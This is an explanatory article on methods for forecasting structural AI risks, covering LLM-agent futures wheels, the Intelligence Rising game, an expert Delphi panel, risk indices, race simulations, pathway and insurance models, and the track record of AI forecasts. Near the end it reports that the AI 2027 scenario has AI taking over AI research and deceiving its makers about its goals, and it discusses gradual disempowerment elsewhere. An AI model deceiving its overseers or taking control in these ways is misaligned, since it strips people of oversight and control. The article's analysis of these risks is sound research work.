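For each use, six agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each worked through the three rounds without seeing the others' answers. The researchers gave every agent a different attitude to AI, such as alarmed, curious or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the final consequences had been risks. After the three rounds, the agents sorted their consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers ran the process 30 times for each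 use. Depending on the use, the average run produced 86 to 110 consequences and ended with 27 to 47 distinct risks.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople completed futures wheels individually. In each group, 24 people worked without AI and 18 could ask an AI model for suggestions. A separate group of 290 experts then rated risks without knowing where each had come from. In this group, 170 experts rated 110 of the agents' risks and 120 rated 89 of the people's.

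The raters called 103 of the agents' 110 risks systemic. The share was usually much lower for people working without AI. Only 12 per cent of the experts' griefbot risks counted as systemic, although all seven of their risks from the death app did. With AI suggestions available, experts listed between 23 and 32 risks per use, about as many as the agents. The systemic share then ranged from 24 to 63 per cent in the paper's chart, though the lower figure is 43 in its text.

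The agents were good at finding effects on institutions. Besides the overloaded courts, they suggested that companies might start building lifelong profiles of people when they are still children, and that a few dominant suppliers of AI toys could distort what children learn. One of the seven specialists the researchers interviewed said they had never thought about some of the risks in this way. Several said it was easier to start from a list than from a blank page.

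People were better at imagining particular situations. The specialists added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. Others thought of children grieving when a company discontinues a toy, and of the electronic waste that millions of toys would leave behind. The agents had produced no environmental risks. Raters judged the risks identified by people to be more likely and more severe than the agents' risks, but less original.

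### Does "more systemic" mean "more correct"?

We can't tell from the study whether the agents' risks are more correct, because "systemic" describes how far a harm would spread, not whether it will happen. For example, the claim that griefbots will break up whole societies is much more systemic than the claim that some griefbot users will see less of their friends. But it is also less likely, because a great many people would have to withdraw from their friends before it came true.

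The agents also had an advantage because, in the third round, they were instructed to describe consequences with a significant impact, using a definition adapted from the EU's rules. The raters worked from an EU definition too, so an agent could earn the label partly by writing in the right style, with phrases such as "across societies" and "worldwide".

The specialists judged about 75 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic, compared with 93 per cent for the other raters. One specialist doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. Another rejected the risk of a decline in children's social skills because "life will find a way and there will be a contra movement". This objection describes a balancing loop, which was missing from the wheel.

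Repeating the process doesn't solve this problem. New risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs, but this may only reflect the limit of what the model could generate. The researchers also tried Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 for generating consequences, and environmental effects were almost entirely absent from all three models' answers, so varying the attitudes and the suppliers evidently didn't correct the omission.

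Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents to widen the search and people to judge the results, which fits their evidence well. They also warn that ready-made suggestions could narrow people's own thinking. A ministry that stopped brainstorming for itself would move closer to Pilditch's trap. Tracking which of the risks listed for chatbot companions appear would be a useful check, since millions of people already use these chatbots.

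### Intelligence Rising

In a role-play, players choose how to react to each other, often under pressure and without knowing what the others plan, whereas a futures wheel lists people's reactions as consequences. According to a project page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game *Intelligence Rising* so that decision-makers could test their assumptions about AI. It has five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

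In the role-play, teams represent leading AI companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. In each round, a team decides what to research, how to spend its resources and whom to bargain with. It can announce some decisions and keep others secret. Facilitators use dice and their own judgement to decide what happens, then describe the new state of the world. The teams continue towards AI powerful enough to transform society, unless a disaster or an agreement stops them.

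*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to make the situation less stable, and cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Companies and their governments wanted different things, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

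Cybersecurity also came up repeatedly, and the race model helps explain why it matters. Suppose a rival steals the leader's research and cuts the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.05, with enmity at 0.5. The level of safety the leader can maintain then falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Protecting a model from theft can therefore make its developer more careful in other ways, even if the thieves would never misuse it.

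These findings are weaker evidence than one might expect from 43 games. The same people designed the games, ran them and wrote the paper, and record forms exist for only 17 of the games. Sterman also had few reliable records of his beer games, but he could compare the players' costs with those of a simple rule. Nobody has an equivalent benchmark for how a government should behave as transformative AI is developed.

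A game's rules also affect its result. If a game rewards the first team to build powerful AI, players will probably race. Racing in a game doesn't show that real governments would race, since their leaders face voters, courts and much larger losses. Researchers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. For example, they could run 20 games in which the winner takes everything and 20 in which second place is nearly as good, then compare how much teams spend on safety in each set.

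Even so, a single role-play can reveal a possibility that planners have missed. If one team finds a way around an agreement that looked sound, negotiators have learned about a loophole, even if that team was unusual.

### Which structural risks do the exercises leave out?

The table compares what three of these exercises cover. The entries for the British scenarios are based on the six uncertainties and the scenario summaries, and those for Intelligence Rising are based on the main themes that the facilitators report.

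| Mechanism | Government Office for Science | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Fröhling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races between developers | Yes, especially in Take-Off | Yes, the main subject | No |
| Weaker nuclear deterrence | Military rivalry only | Not a main theme | No |
| Cyber conflict | Yes | Yes | Crime and fraud only |
| Interacting trading programs | No | No | No |
| Many firms using one model | Partly, through dependence on a few suppliers | Not a main theme | Partly, through cultural uniformity |
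| Gradual disempowerment | Partly, through job losses and dependence on AI | Not a main theme | Partly, through lost skills |

Races and cyberattacks receive the most attention, probably because they have recognisable opponents and make good stories. There is no such opponent when ten lenders choose the same supplier. The agents' wheels leave out races because all four uses are personal products and the researchers didn't ask about competition between the companies that make them.

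Gradual disempowerment is hard to include in scenarios because it is slow. The British scenarios run to 2030, with only a short outlook to 2040. In the invented model of resistance, reliance on AI after four years is almost the same whether resistance holds or fades, although the eventual outcomes are very different. To cover gradual disempowerment, a planner would need a scenario that lasts decades or one that starts after most of the delegation to AI has happened.

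The Government Office for Science encourages departments to add detail for their own areas, which could fill some of the gaps. In Augmented Growth, for example, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks. A financial regulator could ask what that would mean for trading. In the flash crash of 2010, trades went through too fast for a human supervisor to check each one.

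## How do expert panels, indices and simulations estimate structural risk?

A regulator needs at least rough numbers to choose between the scenarios it has written. It can poll experts to get them. Other proposed methods are combining statistics into an index, simulating how companies behave, and asking insurers to price a scenario. Only some of these methods produce probabilities.

### The Delphi method

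Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a set of questions anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the comments, and each expert may revise their answers. This usually happens two or three times.

Anonymity matters because people in a meeting tend to defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. Revision helps to separate real disagreement from confusion. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI-driven market crash at 60 per cent and the others say about 5. If her comment shows that she was counting any bad day on the stock exchange as a crash, she can correct her answer. If it points out a weakness that the others had overlooked, they can move towards hers. However, when the answers converge, the organiser can't easily tell whether people were persuaded or gave in to the majority.

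*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 risks. The team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of those experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that could occur by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm in another area, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

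Without new measures, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, it stayed above 10 per cent for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The estimate was at least 5 per cent for all 24. The table gives the four highest figures among the panel's five most severe risks.

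| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

### Races and concentrated power

The risks in the last two rows are the most clearly structural. "Competitive dynamics" covers races in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates wealth and power among those who own or have access to it.

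Their order in the table means little because the 95 per cent confidence intervals largely overlap, running from about 12 to 22 per cent for competitive dynamics and from 12 to 25 per cent for power centralisation. Pragmatic measures cut the figure for competitive dynamics by more than half, but the figure for power centralisation by only about two-fifths. The starting figures can't explain this difference. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall, but power centralisation started higher and fell less.

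The experts' comments suggest a better explanation. One thought that the industry could calm a race quite easily, because no developer wants a disaster that turns the public against all of them. This expert suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it, but was less sure about races between countries. Another expected companies to release models they knew were likely to do harm, as car and chemical companies had done with their products. On power centralisation, one expert argued that the companies developing AI are also best placed to profit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself.

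However, the instructions didn't define "pragmatic measure". An expert who imagined a binding agreement between developers would expect a much larger effect on races than one who imagined a voluntary pledge. The fall from 16.6 to 7 per cent is therefore weak evidence that any particular policy would work.

Experts in a Delphi study can also pass on mistakes to each other, because the organisers return their comments to the panel and nobody is necessarily responsible for checking them. One expert wrote that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, now mainly AI companies, had roughly quadrupled their share of the index within five years, to 38 per cent, but the ten largest already made up more than a quarter of the index in 2020.

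The panel also judged that the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern them are most responsible for addressing most of the risks, and that users and the public are most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues observe that developers and governing bodies could weaken together. A developer under competitive pressure has a reason to lobby for looser rules, and looser rules increase the pressure on its rivals.

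### Who answered, and what did they count?

Saeri and colleagues invited experts from their own database and asked them to nominate colleagues. They also recruited through professional networks and let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. About 79 per cent of those whose region was recorded came from North America or Europe.

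People who worry about AI are probably more likely to study its risks for a living and to answer a survey about them. The survey's design may have strengthened this selection effect, because the experts chose their own areas of expertise and gave probabilities only for those. Sixty-eight claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 80 in power centralisation.

The whole panel was asked to name the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, but competitive dynamics was not in the top five. Specialists may overrate their own subject, or the other experts may have named the weapons and dangerous systems that a race might produce instead of the race itself. Anyone who treats structure as a perspective on risk would expect this difficulty, since a race does most of its damage by making other risks worse.

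The definition of catastrophe is very broad. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing. That is a serious loss, but few people would put it in the same class as a million deaths. The researchers had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because testers told them that some risks exceeded that figure every year.

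News reports can easily leave out this detail. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20 per cent risk of AI acquiring the means to make weapons, or doing damage on a scale that "could kill millions". But an expert could have arrived at 20 per cent by thinking mainly about expensive cyberattacks that killed few people.

The averages also hide disagreement. If eight experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent and two put it at 80 per cent, the average is 20 per cent, a figure none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

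### Do the probabilities fit together?

The 24 figures cannot simply be combined into a total risk from AI, because the risks are not independent. For example, a race could lead a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities, which a criminal could then use for a cyberattack, and that one event would count under three headings. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). With complete overlap, however, the total would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5 per cent.

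The study therefore gives no total and warns against inferring one. It would have helped to ask the experts directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any cause, so that readers could compare the answer with the separate figures.

The expected number of risks that cause a catastrophe is easier to calculate, because averages can be added even when the events are related. The panel's figures put 18 risks at 10 per cent or more and the other six at 5 per cent or more. They therefore imply that, without new measures, an average of at least 2.1 of the 24 risks (18 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.05) will have caused a catastrophe by September 2030. If that seems too high, the individual figures may be too high as well, or the experts may have had fairly modest catastrophes in mind.

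### A structural risk index

Kilian proposes to measure the pressures that produce structural risk instead of estimating the chance of disaster. His model is the political risk index, which companies use to compare how stable countries are. The structural risk index would have four dimensions:

- **Diffusion** is how quickly AI improves and how widely it spreads, including through models that anyone can download.
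- **Integration** is how far businesses and armed forces build AI into their operations.
- **Policy** is whether governments and companies introduce and carry out protective measures, or weaken and abandon them.
- **Dependence** is how much people and organisations rely on AI, including for making decisions.

An analyst would collect data on each dimension, convert them to a common scale such as 1 to 100, and combine them into one score. Some of the data would be statistics from bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Experts would have to estimate the rest, for example by assessing press reports about military uses of AI.

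Suppose two countries receive these scores, where a higher number always means more risk. A high score for policy therefore means weak protection.

| | Diffusion | Integration | Policy | Dependence | Equal weights | 40% on diffusion, 20% on each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 55 | **60** |
| Country B | 50 | 50 | 70 | 60 | **57.5** | 56 |

AI is spreading quickly in country A, but A has good rules. Country B is adopting AI more slowly, but has weaker protection and more dependence. B ranks as riskier if all four dimensions count equally, at 25 per cent each, while A ranks as riskier if diffusion counts for 40 per cent. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the order changes when the weight on diffusion passes about 31 per cent. The data can't determine whether the right weight is 25 or 40 per cent, so a government that dislikes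 its ranking could find defensible weights that improve it.

Converting the data to a common scale also involves a choice. Often, the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100. If 10, 20 and 30 per cent of firms in three countries use AI, the country at 20 per cent scores 50. Adding a fourth country at 60 per cent lowers that score to 20, although AI use in the country that received it has not changed.

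Some of the dimensions also overlap. Kilian acknowledges that an organisation's dependence on AI is quite similar to integration, so a country where businesses adopt AI rapidly could score highly twice for the same thing. Averaging the scores also misses interactions between dimensions. A country with 100 for dependence and 0 for policy gets the same average as one with 50 for each, but the dangers they face may be very different.

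Kilian sets out example variables and data sources but doesn't calculate a score for any country, and no well-known index measures structural risk in this way. Among the closest existing indices, Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries by how active they are in AI, and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index rates how ready they are to adopt it. Attracting more AI investment generally improves a country's position in the Stanford ranking, but it could also raise the country's score on a structural risk index.

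The index would probably be most useful for tracking one country over time, with the weights held fixed. Kilian suggests watching for more automation together with fewer jobs, which could mean that an economy needs people less. A minister could act on that change whether the country's total score was 55 or 57.5.

### Simulating a race with agents

Kilian would also use the index to set the starting conditions for simulations. Simulations can show how quickly and how far influences reinforce each other, whereas a causal loop diagram shows only which ones do.

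In an agent-based model, the programmer creates a set of agents, which may represent people, companies or states, and gives each one rules for responding to the others. The programmer then has a computer apply the rules repeatedly to see what pattern develops. Since chance usually plays a part, the programmer runs the model hundreds or thousands of times, then changes a rule and repeats the runs. The agents need not be AI systems, and their rules can be very simple. Kilian warns that a model with too many agents and details stops being useful, because its purpose is to find general principles rather than to copy reality.

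He found very little work of this kind on AI risk. One example is *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2022), by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues. It builds on a model from *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues. Developers in this model copy whoever is doing well, whereas teams in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues calculate their best move.

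The developers compete in pairs for a prize. Each is either careful or careless. Careless developers work faster, but their project may end in a disaster in which they lose everything they would have won. Every so often, a developer compares its results with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the first is to copy it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, careful development takes three years, and careless development takes two but leads to disaster half the time. The table shows what a developer earns per year on average.

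| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 16.7 | 0 |
| **Developer is careless** | 25 | 12.5 |

Two careful developers share the prize after three years, so each earns 50/3, or 16.7, a year. Two careless ones share it after two years, but only half the time, so each earns 12.5 a year on average. Both do better if both are careful, but a careless developer earns more whatever its rival does, so carelessness spreads as others copy it.

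The result depends on the risk of disaster and on how much faster careless development is. Here, careless development is s = 1.5 times as fast as careful development. Han and colleagues' equations imply that developers as a group are better off being careful if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent. But copying tends to make developers careful only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. Between those figures, developers tend to become careless although this makes them worse off. If careless development is three times as fast, the range is 67 to 89 per cent.

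Even above the upper figure, the outcome depends on how many developers are careful at the start. If the risk is 90 per cent and nearly every developer is careless, a single careful one still loses every race, so the others have no reason to copy it. Being careful becomes the better strategy only once about 18 per cent of developers are careful. This is one reason to run such a model many times from different starting points.

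Cimpeanu and colleagues then changed which developers compete with and copy one another. The conflict between private and common interest remained when all developers had similar numbers of connections, but became much smaller when a few had many connections and most had few. The researchers concluded that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of developers. The result is encouraging for AI, which has a few very prominent companies, but it also means the model's case for regulation depends heavily on a pattern of influence that nobody has measured.

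The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the careless developer, and this assumption matters at least as much. At a 20 per cent risk, two careless developers earn 20 a year each, compared with 16.7 for two careful ones, so speed is the better choice in the model. Together, the careless pair earn 6.7 a year more. But if one race in five also did 70 worth of damage to the public, that damage would average 7 a year over a two-year race. Society would then be better off with careful developers, even though the damage to outsiders was smaller than the prize. Such a model can show when regulation is unnecessary only if it includes harm to the public.

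### Tracing a path from hazard to harm

A risk pathway model describes the steps by which a hazard could become a harm, so that people can see where to interrupt them. Unlike a futures wheel, which maps whatever might follow from a technology, it traces the path to one particular harm. In Chin's (2025) procedure, from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, an analyst identifies a hazard, the event that releases it and the consequence, then adds other contributing conditions and draws the whole path as a flowchart.

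For the lenders in the earlier examples, a pathway could look like this:

1. Hazard: ten lenders use the same model to judge borrowers.
2. Event: the supplier releases a faulty update.
3. Consequence: all ten turn away sound businesses, and some of those businesses fail.
4. Contributing conditions: the lenders install updates on the same day and no longer employ loan officers.

Each step has a different possible remedy. Lenders could use several suppliers, install updates at different times or keep some loan officers. Staggering the updates is probably the cheapest, and a group that discussed only "the risk of shared models" might not think of it.

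Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from an AI's competence or failure, whether people or AI systems cause it, whether one agent or several are involved, whether the path to harm is linear, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is a direct or later effect. Political unrest after mass unemployment is an example of a later effect.

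Chin judges the harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to be "internalized", meaning it falls mainly on those directly involved. This is hard to accept for biological weapons, because most victims of an epidemic would not be directly involved.

Linearity is the dimension that matters most for structural risk. Chin notes that people often call a risk structural when it arises mainly from non-linear paths, with feedback loops and cascading effects. A sequence of hazard, event and consequence describes a linear path well, but it fits a race between companies less well, because each company's haste is both a cause and a consequence of the others' haste. The analyst can draw an arrow back to the start, but a remedy at one step of the loop may have little effect. For example, if one developer agrees to test for longer, its rivals may speed up. For such loops, Chin points to systems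 engineering methods that examine how the parts of a system control each other.

### Pricing a story

Pathway models don't have to include numbers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining written scenarios with estimates of how often such events would occur and how much they would cost.

The precedent comes from terrorism insurance. In a 2024 exercise, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the date and time, 100 pounds of explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but an insurer could look up which buildings it insured inside the contaminated area.

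Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write detailed scenarios like this for advanced AI. Underwriters, who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk, would then estimate each scenario's frequency and cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would start again. The main benefit would be to identify possible events that nobody had imagined before. An analyst who uses only past losses leaves out these events, as well as those that people have imagined but not yet seen.

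The simplest version of the calculation comes from insurance. The total loss over a period is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events in that period and each Z is the loss from one of them. Suppose underwriters expect a shared lending model to fail badly once in 50 years on average, at an average cost of $40 billion. Over ten years they expect 0.2 failures and a loss of $8 billion. The likeliest loss is still nothing, since there is an 82 per cent chance that no failure happens. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the example that Carpenter and colleagues give, about 8 per cent of failures would cost more than $100 billion. A distribution with more extreme losses could make that share much larger with the same average, and there are no past failures to show which distribution is right.

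Carpenter and colleagues stress that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. This is sensible because a writer wants a story to be convincing, while an underwriter who isn't attached to it can give it a low probability. The researchers think independence could limit both excessive pessimism and complacency.

The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, however, because insurers using the Atlanta scenario have to estimate the cost of the attack but not its probability. The probability is much harder to estimate. An attack at that corner on that morning is almost impossible, so an underwriter has to decide which similar attacks the scenario represents. If it represents any radioactive bomb in an American city, the probability is far higher, but the detailed loss estimate applies to only a few of those cases.

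The simplest formula also assumes that events happen at a constant average rate and that one loss doesn't affect the next. Structural risks often break both assumptions. After the intrusions of 2026, developers paused some of their work, which presumably made another incident less likely for a while. In a military race, an incident could make the next one more likely. Carpenter and colleagues extend their framework to risks that emerge or change over time, which should help. Gradual disempowerment seems harder for an underwriter to price, because it doesn't happen on a particular date and has no obvious cost in dollars.

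### What would show each method wrong?

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Experts who share definitions | Probabilities | Far more or far fewer catastrophes than the panel expected |
| Risk index | Comparable data and a choice of weights | A score | High-scoring countries suffering no more disruption than others |
| Agent-based model | Rules for how agents behave | Patterns that follow from the rules | Real developers behaving differently, or a result that disappears when a doubtful rule changes |
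| Risk pathway | A hazard and a definite harm | Steps at which to intervene | A remedy that blocks a step but doesn't reduce the harm |
| Dark speculation | Writers and independent underwriters | A range of losses with probabilities | Events much more frequent or expensive than estimated |

The Delphi panel's predictions will be hard to check even after their date passes. The higher figures assume no new measures and the lower ones assume pragmatic measures, so at least one set can't be tested. If governments do something in between, people could argue over both sets. A single period without catastrophes would not refute the panel either, because the catastrophes it assessed may tend to happen together or not at all.

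Researchers could test an index sooner, because it covers many countries and new data arrive every year. Its designers would first have to publish the weights and name the kinds of disruption they expect in high-scoring countries. Otherwise, they could adjust the weights afterwards until the index appeared to have worked.

Researchers can test part of an agent-based model now by paying people to play the race it simulates and checking whether they copy successful rivals as the simulated agents do. A bank could test a pathway by sending a faulty update to a copy of its lending system and timing how long staff take to notice.

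## How accurate has foresight about AI been?

The MIT Delphi panel's estimates run to 2030, so it is too early to check them, but the target dates of some earlier AI forecasts have passed. Most of these forecasts predicted what AI systems would be able to do, such as how well they would score on a mathematics test. Structural risk depends more on how AI affects jobs, elections and relations between states, and forecasters have made far fewer checkable predictions about those effects. Someone who predicts test scores well may still be poor at predicting how a labour market or a government will respond.

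### How to score a forecast

The best-known measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question.

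Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. Someone who believes there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90 per cent to sound more decisive, they expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

The score is much less informative about rare events. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a war caused by AI next year at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. If there is no war, they score 0.0001 and 0.01, so the first looks slightly better. But even if the second expert is right, nine years in ten will pass without a war. It would take many years, or many similar questions, to tell which expert to believe.

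### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear war with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months.

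Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that run to 2100, they instead rewarded people for predicting each group's typical answers, because the outcomes would not be known in time to award prizes.

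The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The gap hardly narrowed over months of paid debate.

The institute later tried again with smaller groups from the two extremes. The worried participants, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for the questions answerable by 2030 that would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Most of their disagreement is therefore likely to remain, whatever happens in the next few years.

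### Forecasts of what AI can do

So far 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known answers, which the institute reviews in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across the Olympiad and three written tests for language models, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

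A forecaster who underestimated the general pace of AI would get all four of these results wrong, so they aren't really independent tests. But the forecasters weren't simply cautious about technology, because they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median was not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

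The institute had also hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The experts' better record of predicting AI test results is a reason to take their view of AI progress more seriously, but it doesn't show that 3 per cent is a better estimate of extinction risk than 0.38 per cent.

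The institute has seen a similar pattern in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it wrote that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert still puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) as far off as 2050, on a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century.

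People who follow AI closely have made more accurate forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Test | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
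| Machine learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored much higher on some of these tests, which helped some respondents. The forecasts were still good, with some too high and others too low.

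One apparent forecasting error may have been due to flaws in the test. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores for fixing software did not come closer to 90 per cent. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI then audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had checks that reject correct answers. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84 per cent, so the forecast of 88 may have been out of reach for any model that had not seen the answers during training.

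The same respondents did worse when asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models are. They gave a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent each time, although three questions are too few to conclude much from.

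### How AI 2027 has fared

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it contains many figures with dates. It follows a fictional company that automates its own research and develops superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its writers, announced it as a highly uncertain story that they hoped would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare", but they could later compare its figures with events.

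The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures progress as a fraction of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario has a company's revenue doubling in six months and in reality this takes a year, the pace is 50 per cent. In February 2026, the paper put the overall pace at about 65 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but the best score for fixing software in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, well short of the predicted 85. The scenario also has its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The paper estimates that the real lead was two months at most, and in the race model a smaller lead means less safety.

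The figure of 65 per cent depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so the graders averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75 per cent. One prediction has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 66 per cent of the pace on that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace on a corrected path from the same model.

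In August the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, since the graders dropped the old predictions for mid-2025, including the one about fixing software. They also admitted two clear misses. The Chinese government had not, as far as they knew, merged the country's AI projects into one national effort, and a survey showed no increase in the American public's concern about AI. They called the second miss their biggest error.

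This record is better than that of most commentary on AI, and the writers deserve credit for publishing their misses. However, they graded themselves, and a single figure for pace makes sense only if events are following the story's path at a different speed. In their February review, they also compared the story's qualitative claims with events and found most of them on track. But the most distinctive claims, in which AI takes over AI research and deceives its makers about its goals, concern 2027, so success with the earlier part is weak evidence for them.

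### Can AI forecast better than people?

If AI became much better than people at forecasting, it might also help with structural risks. Researchers disagree about how close it is.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between AI bots and its professional forecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists the bots' results on a scale where zero means they matched the professionals' skill. They scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may not have grown, but it had not clearly closed. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in the spring 2026 contest, ten professionals answered 99 of the questions and again beat the bots.

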